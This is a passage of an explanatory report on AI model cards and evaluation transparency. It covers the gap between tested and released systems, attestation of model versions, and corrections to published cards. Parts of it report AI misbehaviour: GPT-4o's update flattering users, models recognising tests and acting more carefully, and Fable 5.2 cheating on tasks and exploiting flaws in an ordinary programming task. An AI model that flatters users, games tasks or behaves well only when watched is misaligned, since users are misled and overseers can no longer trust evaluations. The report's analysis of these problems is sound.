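By publishing the 61.3 percent, OpenAI made itself easy to criticize. Its competitors may have a larger gap, but nobody can tell, because OpenAI's is the first model card for a classifier of this kind. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) had described the problem in April. No company wants to be the first to publish imperfect results when there are no others to compare them with, and if they all reason this way, none will publish. Competition puts little pressure on them to do so, because there are fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images and changing supplier is expensive.

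Margaret Mitchell, who led the work on the original model card template, co-wrote both this article and Rodriguez and colleagues' commentary on OpenAI's card. Both groups argue that a platform that knows a classifier's weaknesses can work around them, such as by lowering the threshold for flagging an image or sending more images to human reviewers. Without that information, teams set thresholds badly or give up on the tools. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that companies fear criticism and even liability, but write that hiding the risks doesn't remove them.

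That argument is hard to answer when it comes to protecting the children concerned. A platform can't address a gap it doesn't know about, and an average of 85 percent might persuade it that it needs no other protection. But the first company to publish still takes a risk. A nervous buyer might choose a competitor that has published nothing, and a claimant might quote the card in court. François and colleagues think openness can earn trust, as it did among developers of general-purpose models, but those developers had many more competitors.

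Buyers could reduce the disadvantage of reporting results candidly by asking every supplier for the same figures. ROOST has taken a small step in this direction. Its review software, Coop, has a space for a model card beside every outside classifier and leaves it visibly empty if the supplier provides none, which at least makes unreported results look less like good ones. ROOST is not a neutral judge of OpenAI's card, since it was a launch partner for the classifier and its founding president, Camille François, co-wrote both articles.

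Another objection is that offenders could use published weaknesses to avoid detection. François and colleagues reply that offenders discover weaknesses anyway, and that platforms should have several layers of protection so that no single failure lets an offender through. This reply is more convincing for a detection rate across a large group of images, which gives an offender little practical help, than for a list of edits that defeat the classifier, which an offender could use directly. A company can publish the rate and share the list privately with the platforms that use its product.

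### Keeping the test questions secret

The best way to let outsiders check a score is to publish every question, the model's answer and the mark it received. Batzner and colleagues' repository has an optional file for these records. A researcher can use it to find marking errors or recalculate the results for a particular group without paying to run the test again.

Publishing the questions can also spoil the test, because they may end up in a later model's training data. Epoch AI warns that agents with web access sometimes find the original dataset during a test, and that testers have to keep updating their lists of blocked websites.

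Most of the details in a good report carry no such risk. A developer can publish the model version, settings, tools, number of attempts, scoring rule and results for each group while keeping the questions private. It can also publish a sample question, as the STREAM standard calls for. Outsiders still can't repeat a private test, so somebody they trust has to run it for them.

Test images of child abuse have to be kept secret, because possessing them is a crime in most countries. François and colleagues suggest that a trusted organisation keep a set of verified images on a closed server. Developers would submit their classifiers and receive results broken down by type of image and demographic group, in a standard form that they could put in their model cards. Because every developer would take the same test, a company could show how its weaknesses compare with everyone else's, which would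 make it easier to be candid about them.

The server would be useful only if the classifiers had not been trained on its images. François and colleagues propose the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as one of the organisations to run it, but the Center also gave OpenAI access to material from past cases to train and test its classifier. If the server used the same cases, OpenAI's classifier would have an unfair advantage. The operator could avoid this by setting aside images from new cases before any developer trains on them.

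## Whether the tested system is the one people use

A developer can describe a test completely, and an outsider can repeat it and get the same score, even if no customer uses the tested system. The score then describes a system similar to the product. How similar depends on details that developers change for ordinary reasons, some between the last test and the release, and others every few weeks after release.

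### What can change between the test and the product

Suppose a company sells an assistant that answers questions about medicines, and every statement in the middle column below is true. In the table, "checkpoint" means a version of a model saved at one point in its training, and "system prompt" means the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message.

| What differs | True statement in the card | What customers get |
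|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The model refused 97 percent of requests for forged prescriptions. | The developer tested a checkpoint from three weeks before the end of training. Later training made the model more compliant. |
| System prompt | It told users with chest pain to call a doctor in 99 percent of cases. | The developer's own app instructs it to. A pharmacy that builds on the same model has to write that instruction itself. |
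| Safeguards | It gave no dangerous doses in 1,000 attempts to trick it. | A filter caught 60 bad answers during the test. The hospital edition has no filter. |
| Tools | It answered 94 percent of questions about drug interactions correctly. | In the test it could search a database. The free edition answers from memory. |
| Routing | It scored 91 percent on a pharmacy exam. | At busy times, software sends most questions to a smaller model. |
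| Later updates | It seldom agreed with users' mistaken beliefs about drugs. | A month later, the developer retrained it on ratings from users, who preferred agreement. |
| Mix of requests | Two percent of its answers contained an error. | The test covered common drugs. Most customers ask about rare ones. |

Real cards contain many differences between the tested system and the released one, usually with a note somewhere. METR (2026) says it tested an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 and dates its observations to 23 September. Anthropic released the finished model on 9 November. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June, Anthropic had experts test whether an earlier version without refusal training could help with biological weapons. Anthropic did not directly compare that version with the final one, but expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar.

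According to the same card, the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors, and Anthropic largely fixed this by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service. A company that builds a counselling app on the model writes its own system prompt, so its users don't benefit from the fix unless the company makes a similar change.

A model's name may not identify which version people are using. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), ChatGPT received new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, while OpenAI's coding product Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions under the same names. OpenAI distinguishes the versions by month in the card. It ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which most people use, and the tests of dangerous abilities at the highest. Each choice makes sense for its purpose,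 but a ChatGPT subscriber who moves the effort slider to the top gets the stronger abilities, while the safety scores were measured at the lowest setting.

### The leaderboard version of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, on 5 April 2025. In the announcement, Meta reported a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors see two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the one they prefer. The score put Meta in second place. Meta accurately attributed it to an "experimental chat version", but had not released that version, so people who downloaded Maverick got a different one.

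LMArena said within days that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the answers themselves, and tightened its rules for developers. When LMArena put the downloadable version through the same voting, it ranked about 32nd.

Developers routinely build variants of a model, and Meta had labelled this one. But most readers would assume that a score in an announcement describes the product being announced, and they could not learn from the label how much the two versions differed. Meta would have shown the difference by also publishing the released model's score.

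### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that passed its tests but failed in use. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

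The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had tested the combined model before release. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in a live trial seemed to like the model. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It gave more weight to the test results than to the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call".

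The live trial matters most here because real users were talking to the real system, so it had none of the mismatches in the table above. But its measure failed. OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had just trained the model to earn, so a model that had learned to flatter people would do well. Testing the exact product prevents those mismatches, but it doesn't correct a flawed measure.

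GPT-4o's system card did not cover any of this. OpenAI described its safety testing in system cards for big launches, and it considered the April version a fairly subtle update, one of a series since the original release in May 2024. It did not announce the update in advance, and it admits that its release notes included too little about what had changed. OpenAI has since promised to publish known limitations with smaller updates too, and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release.

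OpenAI's reporting was more informative in October 2025, after it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of the model.

| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies to users with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Acceptable replies to users at risk of unhealthy emotional dependence | 50.7% | 97.6% |
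| Correct answers to short factual questions | 46% | 44% |
| Hallucination rate on those questions | 49% | 52% |

Anyone relying on results for the August version would have been too pessimistic about mental health and slightly too optimistic about facts. But OpenAI created the two tests in the top rows along with the update and ran them on the older model afterwards. No card could have reported the 27.3 percent while people were using the August version, because nobody had measured it.

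### The safeguard that Fable 5's users could not see

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, many of its customers were using two models. Classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. The older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests instead, and the user saw a notice. In the launch post, Anthropic estimated that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

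That average would have misled a biologist, because the post also says that Fable would hand most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. A laboratory paying for Fable might mostly have been using Opus. By default, programmers who connected to the model directly got a refusal with a reason instead of an answer from Opus.

A further safeguard covered requests for help developing the most advanced language models, such as designing the systems used to train them. The card originally said that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user", as quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make its answers less useful by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or adding a small amount of extra training. The launch post covered the three visible safeguards but not this one.

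Anthropic expected to weaken Fable's answers in about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. The effect was negligible for nearly everyone, but if those organisations sent 0.1 percent of all requests and received every weakened answer, about three in ten of their answers would have been weakened. Some of them might also have been testing Fable's ability to do AI research, and they would have published scores for a model that Anthropic was secretly holding back.

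Unlike in the other two cases, the card was accurate. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in a paragraph of a 319-page document, and readers found it within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. They objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. Disclosure in a card doesn't meet that standard, because a person reading a poor answer has no way to connect it with that paragraph.

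Anthropic apologised and changed course within two days. Requests of this kind would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and the company rewrote the relevant parts of the card. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) gives the company's explanation. Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly, and a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people probing it for weaknesses. An invisible one can be narrower, with fewer false alarms. These were real advantages, but hiding the safeguard made every answer on the subject suspect. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms after the change.

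Cards for such products also have to distinguish the configurations. Anthropic decided case by case whether to test Mythos 5, which lacks the safeguards, or Fable 5, which has them, and promised to state which one it had tested. In the card's first edition, charts in three sections were wrongly labeled Mythos instead of Fable.

Anthropic published a direct comparison of the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The two have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so any real gap between their scores must come from the safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench because cybersecurity safeguards interrupted unrelated tasks. According to paddo, all the successful attacks in Anthropic's tests were against the fallback model, Opus. A buyer who wants to know how well Fable resists attack therefore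 needs results for Opus as well.

### When a model recognises a test

Even if a developer tests the exact product, with every prompt and filter in place, the results can be misleading if the model recognises the test and behaves differently, for example by acting more carefully than it would in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Tests of behaviour are often easy to recognise because they may feature fictional companies, unusually tidy files and an obvious opportunity to misbehave.

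How far test results differ from behaviour in real use depends on how often the model recognises a test and how much its behaviour then changes. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 percent of test scenarios, recognises 43 percent of them as tests, and always behaves well in those. All the misbehaviour then comes from the other 57 percent, where the rate is 4 ÷ 0.57, or about 7 percent. A developer could tolerate the difference between 4 and 7 percent. But the calculation assumes that the scenarios the model recognises are otherwise like the rest. If it recognises precisely those that offer a chance to do serious harm, the test may provide no information about how it would act given a real chance.

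The simplest way to measure whether a model recognizes a test is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. In its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI calls written reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded "verbalized metagaming." Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16 percent of samples, down from 43 percent for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast. Anthropic, by contrast, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier Anthropic models.

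A fall in this figure is hard to interpret, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic therefore also examines models' internal activity while they work. According to hugobowne's summary of its April 2026 results in *Evaluation Awareness*, the model showed internal signs of awareness without mentioning it in 6.5 percent of conversation turns, mentioned it without clear internal signs in 0.8 percent, and did both in 0.3 percent. Someone who read only the text would have missed about six in seven of these clear cases. Another 9.4 percent of turns were ambiguous.

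*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the newest figures, which come from Anthropic's November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript of a behavioural test, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made.

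| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

On this measure, awareness influenced at least one choice in more than 40% of transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that this lowers its confidence in the safety results. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers don't know how much to adjust their own confidence.

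One way to test whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested is to change that belief. In the June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic describes suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. An outsider can use a cruder method and tell the model it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in an environment that tempts the model to cheat on a task. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent after peralice added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57 to 53 percent.

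This work took a couple of days, covered one environment and used a sentence that no real customer would write, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, it suggests that some of Fable 5.2's apparent improvement in honesty may come from spotting traps. On peralice's wider set of tests, the model cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, but it also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had built as a trap.

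### Tests drawn from real use

Developers can build tests from real conversations to make the tests harder to recognise and closer to the work people actually do. OpenAI does this in two ways, to answer different questions.

OpenAI's Production Benchmarks consist of conversations that represent difficult cases from real use. OpenAI introduced them because models were getting nearly perfect marks on its older tests of disallowed content. It chose cases that existing models handled badly, and warns that the resulting error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". A failure rate of 10 percent on these benchmarks does not mean that one ChatGPT reply in ten breaks the rules.

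Nor does a better score on such a test guarantee better behaviour overall. In this invented example, 1 percent of real requests are difficult.

| | Fails on difficult requests | Fails on ordinary requests | Fails in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Model B | 8% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The last column weights each rate by how common the requests are. For Model A, the calculation is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.1. Model B fails less often than Model A on a benchmark of difficult cases, but almost three times as often in use. It may still be the better choice if failures on the difficult requests do far more harm than other failures.

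Testing a new model on cases that an old model failed also exaggerates the improvement. If two equally good models each fail at random on 10 percent of requests, then on a benchmark made only of the first model's failures, the first would score zero and the second about 90 percent. This may explain part of the rise in scores in the October 2025 addendum, because OpenAI had built the new tests around its existing models' weaknesses. Failures fell by 90 percent on the mental health test and by 95 percent on the emotional dependence test, while OpenAI's overall estimate was that the update had reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80 percent.

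A developer needs a representative sample of conversations to estimate how often a model will fail in ordinary use. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.5 card that it made such estimates before release, using a sample that resembled normal traffic, with details that could identify users removed. Such a sample gives a realistic rate for common problems but contains few serious ones. The test also replays conversations that people had with an older model, and they might have replied differently to the new one.

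Both methods depend on the marking, which another language model usually does. When GPT-5.5 got a low score for hateful content, OpenAI looked at the cases and found requests to translate hateful text. Its policies allow such translations.

Simulated users avoid the problem of replaying old conversations, because they can respond to whatever the new model writes. OpenAI uses them to test long conversations about mental health. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on the self-harm part of this test, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model on real users. It released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. The test may have exaggerated the problem, because the simulated users were deliberately adversarial, or the live trial may have been too small to reveal an increase in something rare. OpenAI published both results,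 so readers could see that the question was open.

### What monitoring after release can add

Some failures are too rare for tests to find reliably. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has a 99 percent chance of missing it. A service with a million conversations a day would produce about ten such replies, which monitoring could catch. Monitoring also covers the system people are currently using, including recent updates and the actual mix of requests.

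Monitoring real use can also catch new problems quickly. After two days of watching real use, OpenAI discovered what its tests had missed in GPT-4o. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests that each look harmless alone, and partly to find harmless requests that its classifiers wrongly flag. Business customers lose some privacy as a result, although Anthropic says that it will not train models on the data and will log every time a person looks at it.

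But monitoring only finds what the developer looks for. Judged by thumbs-up ratings, the flattering GPT-4o would have looked like a success for as long as people enjoyed it. A chat log ends when the user leaves, so the developer seldom learns whether someone followed the advice or what happened next. The developer also gets no logs from people who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

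Buyers would benefit if developers published more of what they learn this way. For Fable 5, monthly figures for the share of requests that went to Opus would have been far more useful than a single estimate from launch week. Those figures should have been separate for biologists, programmers and everyone else.

### Proving which model took the test

Customers of a closed model have to trust the developer when it says that the model in the card is the one answering them. Attestation could replace some of that trust with a check, because an attestation is a cryptographically signed statement that a particular program or model ran on particular hardware.

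1. The developer calculates a fingerprint of the model, a short string of characters computed from its weights. Changing even one weight produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct another model with the same one.
2. The tester loads the model, the questions and the scoring program into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware takes its own fingerprints of everything loaded.
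3. When the test ends, the hardware signs a statement containing the fingerprints and the score, using a secret key that leads back to the chip's manufacturer. The developer puts this statement in the card.
4. A customer's software asks the server for a fresh signed statement of which model it is running and compares the fingerprint with the one in the card. The request includes a random number that the reply must contain, so the server can't send an old statement.

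*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to model cards. It can attest to facts about a model's training data, its training and its test results. It can also produce an "inference card" that ties a single answer to the user's question and to the model that produced it.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test a model when the developer and the auditor do not trust each other. The developer's weights and the auditor's questions are loaded into the protected environment, where neither side can see what the other supplied. Users can later check that they are talking to the audited model. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that runs standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. The approach would suit safety tests with private questions, because otherwise the auditor would have to give the developer the questions or the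 model would have to leave the developer's computers.

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found that protected hardware slowed most typical queries to language models by less than 7 percent, and the largest models hardly at all. The main weakness of this approach is that it depends on trusting the hardware. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted the secret keys that such hardware uses for signing. A developer has the same access to its own servers, so it might be able to do this too.

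A zero-knowledge proof avoids this weakness because it relies on mathematics instead of a chip. It lets a developer prove that a model with a given fingerprint produced certain answers without revealing the weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to show that a private model achieved its stated score on a public test. But the proofs require a lot of computing. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports that proving one run of a language model with 13 billion weights takes just under 15 minutes, although the proof is smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, 500 test questions would take more than five days, and chatbot users could not wait that long for every reply. For now, the method is more practical for an occasional test of a small model than for checking the answers a large one gives its users.

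A fingerprint would have caught only some of the problems in these three cases. LMArena could have compared the fingerprint of Meta's leaderboard entry with that of the download and seen that they were different models. GPT-4o's users would have learned on 24 April that the model had changed, but not that it had started flattering them. For Fable 5, a fingerprint of the weights alone could have misled users, because a weakened answer could still have come with a valid attestation. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, and altering a user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity does not change them.

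The fingerprint would therefore have to cover the system prompt, the filters and the software that chooses between models. Developers change these often, and after each change the fingerprint would no longer match the card. The developer would then have to repeat the tests, or state which results it still considers valid and why. That would be a nuisance, but it would tell customers whether the card's results still apply to the system they use, which they currently can't find out.

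Signing a test result does not improve the test itself. An attested score on textbook questions would not show whether the model could help a novice in a laboratory. A developer could also run twenty tests and publish attestations for only the five that went well, unless it had committed to the full list beforehand. And if a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the customer's copy may behave differently even though its fingerprint matches.

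## Corrections, version histories and automatically written cards

A signed fingerprint could show that a card belongs to the right system, but not that the card is free of mistakes. Cards are long and developers publish them on the day they release a model, so some errors get through, and statements that were true at release can soon become outdated. Readers can cope with this if the developer corrects the card promptly and says exactly what changed.

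### Mistakes in published cards

Anthropic published its card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and corrected it the next day. According to the change log, Anthropic removed a quotation from a section of anecdotes about the model because the words had come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also corrected its account of an outside welfare assessment by Eleos AI Research to match the latest version of that group's report. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so most readers had little chance of noticing that the quotation didn't sound like it.

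Two charts in the same card appear to have captions that name the opposite of what the bars show. The first chart covers questions with a false premise, such as how people apply a theory that doesn't exist. It is captioned "Dishonesty rate", and Mythos Preview has the highest bar, at 80 percent, but the text below describes it as the model most likely to push back. The second is captioned "Hallucination rate", and Mythos Preview again has the highest bars, although the text gives it the lowest hallucination rate in both tests. The bars in both charts presumably show honest answers. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card, reports the second chart this way, with Mythos Preview at 84.8 percent for avoiding hallucination.

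A reader noticed the error in the first caption, then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to check the card's plots for problems, and it flagged both charts. The edition with the 8 April corrections still has the captions. Another online summary, *claude mythos preview*, mentions further corrections on 14 April but doesn't list them, so it is unclear whether Anthropic fixed the captions. Anyone who copies either chart without the text beside it will make Anthropic's most honest model look like its least honest.

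Some errors affect more important statements. For 16 days, the executive summary of the Fable 5 card described the risk from misalignment as "low", while the section it summarised concluded "very low". In the same card, Anthropic described a change to one benchmark's grading that it had not yet made when it ran the tests. Anthropic also corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report on Mythos Preview, three days after publication. It added that staff had tried to defeat only one key component of a system for monitoring the model's training. The finding from that test may still hold, but it covers less of the system than readers would first have thought.

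Old results can also need correcting because of faults or changes in how a test is run. While preparing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic fixed a fault in a tool for OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, and allowed the model to write more at each step. It then retested earlier models and found that it had been underreporting their scores. On another benchmark, MCP Atlas, the score for Opus 4.7 fell from 79.5 to 79.1 percent because the company that runs the test had changed its set-up. Anthropic explained both changes in the new card, which someone looking up an older model might not think to check.

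Most of these examples come from Anthropic because it publishes change logs. A developer without one may have made just as many mistakes.

### The changing figures for GPT-6 Astra

Launch announcements reach more people than cards do, and companies can edit them at any time. OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra on the afternoon of 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and republished it with different figures. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) traced the changes through archived copies of the page.

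| Result | First copy | About three hours later | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Hardest FrontierMath problems, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| Hardest FrontierMath problems, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| OpenAI's version of ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

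Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6 percent, so for a while its lead over Fable looked about twice as large. Other changes raised the scores of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on a healthcare test by more than a point each.

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint, scaffold and run, and that it had made fixes so the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. It was also considering restoring Sol's 5.5 percent score on ExploitBench, because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. The company denied that the figures had anything to do with the post's withdrawal, but gave Fortune two different reasons for it and then declined to disclose the real one.

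Random variation could easily explain some of the changes, such as the rise from 57.7 to 57.9 percent in Astra's coding score. It explains the hallucination rates less convincingly, because both models' rates fell together and then returned to exactly their original values, which looks more like a switch between two sets of results. Knowing the number of questions would help settle this. With 1,000 questions, the 95 percent Wilson interval around 4.2 percent runs from about 3.1 to 5.6 percent, so 2 percent would be surprising. With 100 questions, it runs from about 1.7 to 10.1 percent, which includes 2 percent. But the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI's system card doesn't include the number of questions.

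Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model and test settings are still changing. He wants companies to report what changed about the test when they revise a score. OpenAI would have avoided most of the suspicion by putting a one-line note under each new figure.

### What a useful change log records

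A useful entry gives the date, the old text, the new text, the reason for the change and its effect on the card's conclusions. Anthropic dated all four of the corrections below, but each entry lacks at least one of the other items.

| Correction | Old and new text | Reason | Effect on conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8: token limit in a test | Both, word for word | None | Not stated |
| Fable 5: level of misalignment risk | Both, word for word | To match a later section | Not stated, but clear from the reason |
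| Mythos Preview: quotation | Neither | The words came from another model | Not stated |
| *Alignment Risk Update*: test of monitoring | Described, not quoted | To clarify | Not stated |

How a correction affects conclusions is the hardest part for a reader to work out alone. The Opus 4.8 correction changed the token limit from one million to unlimited. Extra tokens often help a model, so a reader who had compared the score with a rival's score under a one-million-token limit would want to know whether the comparison still holds.

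The earlier invented example of a chatbot's refusal rate shows how a full entry might look.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 14 May, three weeks after release |
| Old text | "The model refused 98 percent of requests for help with fraud." |
| New text | "The model refused 81 percent of requests for help with fraud." |
| Reason | The scoring script counted error messages as refusals. An engineer noticed when she reran the test. |
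| Effect | The model no longer meets the developer's 95 percent minimum for use by banks, so the developer has withdrawn that recommendation. The same script scored the tests on phishing and identity theft, which the developer is now repeating. |

The last sentence matters because one faulty script can produce many wrong figures, and a developer that corrects only the one somebody complained about will leave the rest uncorrected.

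Readers also need the old editions so they can check the log against them. Anthropic has left the original *Alignment Risk Update* online at its own address, and an earlier edition of the Fable 5 card is also available. This helps researchers compare versions, but it can mislead someone who follows an old link, because the uncorrected file doesn't mention that a newer one exists. A permanent page listing every edition, with the latest at the top, would help researchers find old versions and show other readers which one is current.

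### What developers leave out of their change logs

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much a reader can learn from developers' own accounts of changes to their safety frameworks. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version he could retrieve from the twelve developers that published frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, along with each change log, announcement or marked-up copy.

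He then compared twelve pairs of successive versions, commitment by commitment. He counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose or what follows from a result. For each material change, he asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

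Eight of the pairs came with a company account of what had changed, and those pairs contained 392 material changes. Companies did not mention 118 of the changes (30 percent) at all. For another 134, they mentioned the commitment or the general kind of commitment, but not how it had changed. Together, these two groups make up Zhu's headline figure of 64 percent. The other four pairs all came from xAI, which published no account of its changes.

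Across all twelve pairs, 75 percent of the 306 changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Where companies published an account, they failed to identify 70 percent of these changes by the stricter count, compared with 52 percent of changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold partly by a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. It replaced this with a vaguer criterion, acceleration from "historical rates", and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

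Accounts that listed more separate changes tended to omit a smaller share of the material ones, but longer accounts were not noticeably better. Microsoft listed six items for 21 material changes and left 86 percent unidentified, while OpenAI listed twelve for 42 and left 57 percent. This pattern is tentative because it rests on only eight pairs. A redline avoids omissions by marking every change in the text itself. Anthropic published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in which Zhu found 86 material changes.

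The exact percentages depend on judgement. The 64 percent figure fell to 49 percent when Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, and no second person coded the documents. The models' coding often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, but the overall pattern held. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and people who write change logs may just be more enthusiastic about what they have added.

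Zhu left out system cards because they describe a model at one point in time, so his percentages don't apply to them. Changing a promise in a framework alters what the company has to do, whereas correcting a card usually makes it more accurate, so "weakening" has no exact equivalent for cards. Most changes also occur between cards, because a new model gets its own card. The closest parallel to weakening would be a test that appears in one card and is missing from the next, perhaps because the new model did badly. A researcher could compare successive cards in the same way to find out how often developers drop tests without mentioning it.

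Zhu's practical lesson does apply to cards. "Minor corrections" is as uninformative in a card as "clarified our commitments" is in a framework, and developers are just as tempted to publicise changes that make them look good. A redline is also easy to produce for a card, but it would still need a written log, because a reader faced with hundreds of marked changes can't easily separate spelling changes from a changed risk level. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic changed the Fable 5 card to American spelling in the same edition that replaced its account of a safeguard.

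### Cards written by software

Software can fill in part of a card directly from test records. When a test finishes, a script reads the model version, settings, number of attempts and score, and puts them in a table. This prevents anyone from copying figures from last year's card by mistake. But the script will reproduce any error in the records, such as the chatbot's inflated refusal rate.

Language models can write the rest by summarising papers and code. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well they do this in *MetaGAI*. The test covered 2,541 models and datasets, each with a research paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page. To make a reference card for each, one language model picked out relevant passages from all three sources, three small models wrote drafts, and larger ones checked and merged them. Ten other set-ups then wrote cards from the papers alone.

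Three language models scored a sample of the results from 1 to 5 on accuracy and four other qualities. Completeness is the share of the reference card's fields that are also filled in on the new card. These are some of the results for model cards.

| Model | Accuracy | Average of all five qualities | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 4.51 | 4.55 | 78.6% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.32 | 4.28 | 21.6% |
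| Gemma-3-27B | 3.96 | 3.94 | 73.4% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 3.32 | 3.23 | 12.7% |

GPT-5-Mini wrote fairly accurate cards but left out most of the fields, while Gemma filled in far more fields but less accurately. Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source, though it isn't strict, since Qwen3 came first on both.

Qwen3 may have had an advantage, however, because it had also picked out the passages for the reference cards, and a larger Qwen model was one of the judges. The reference cards are imperfect too. Two human experts gave a sample of them an average rating of about 4.1 out of 5. An accuracy score of 4.51 out of 5 doesn't mean that 90 percent of the statements are true. In the earlier check of machine-written cards against their source files, nearly half of the cards failed in at least one section.

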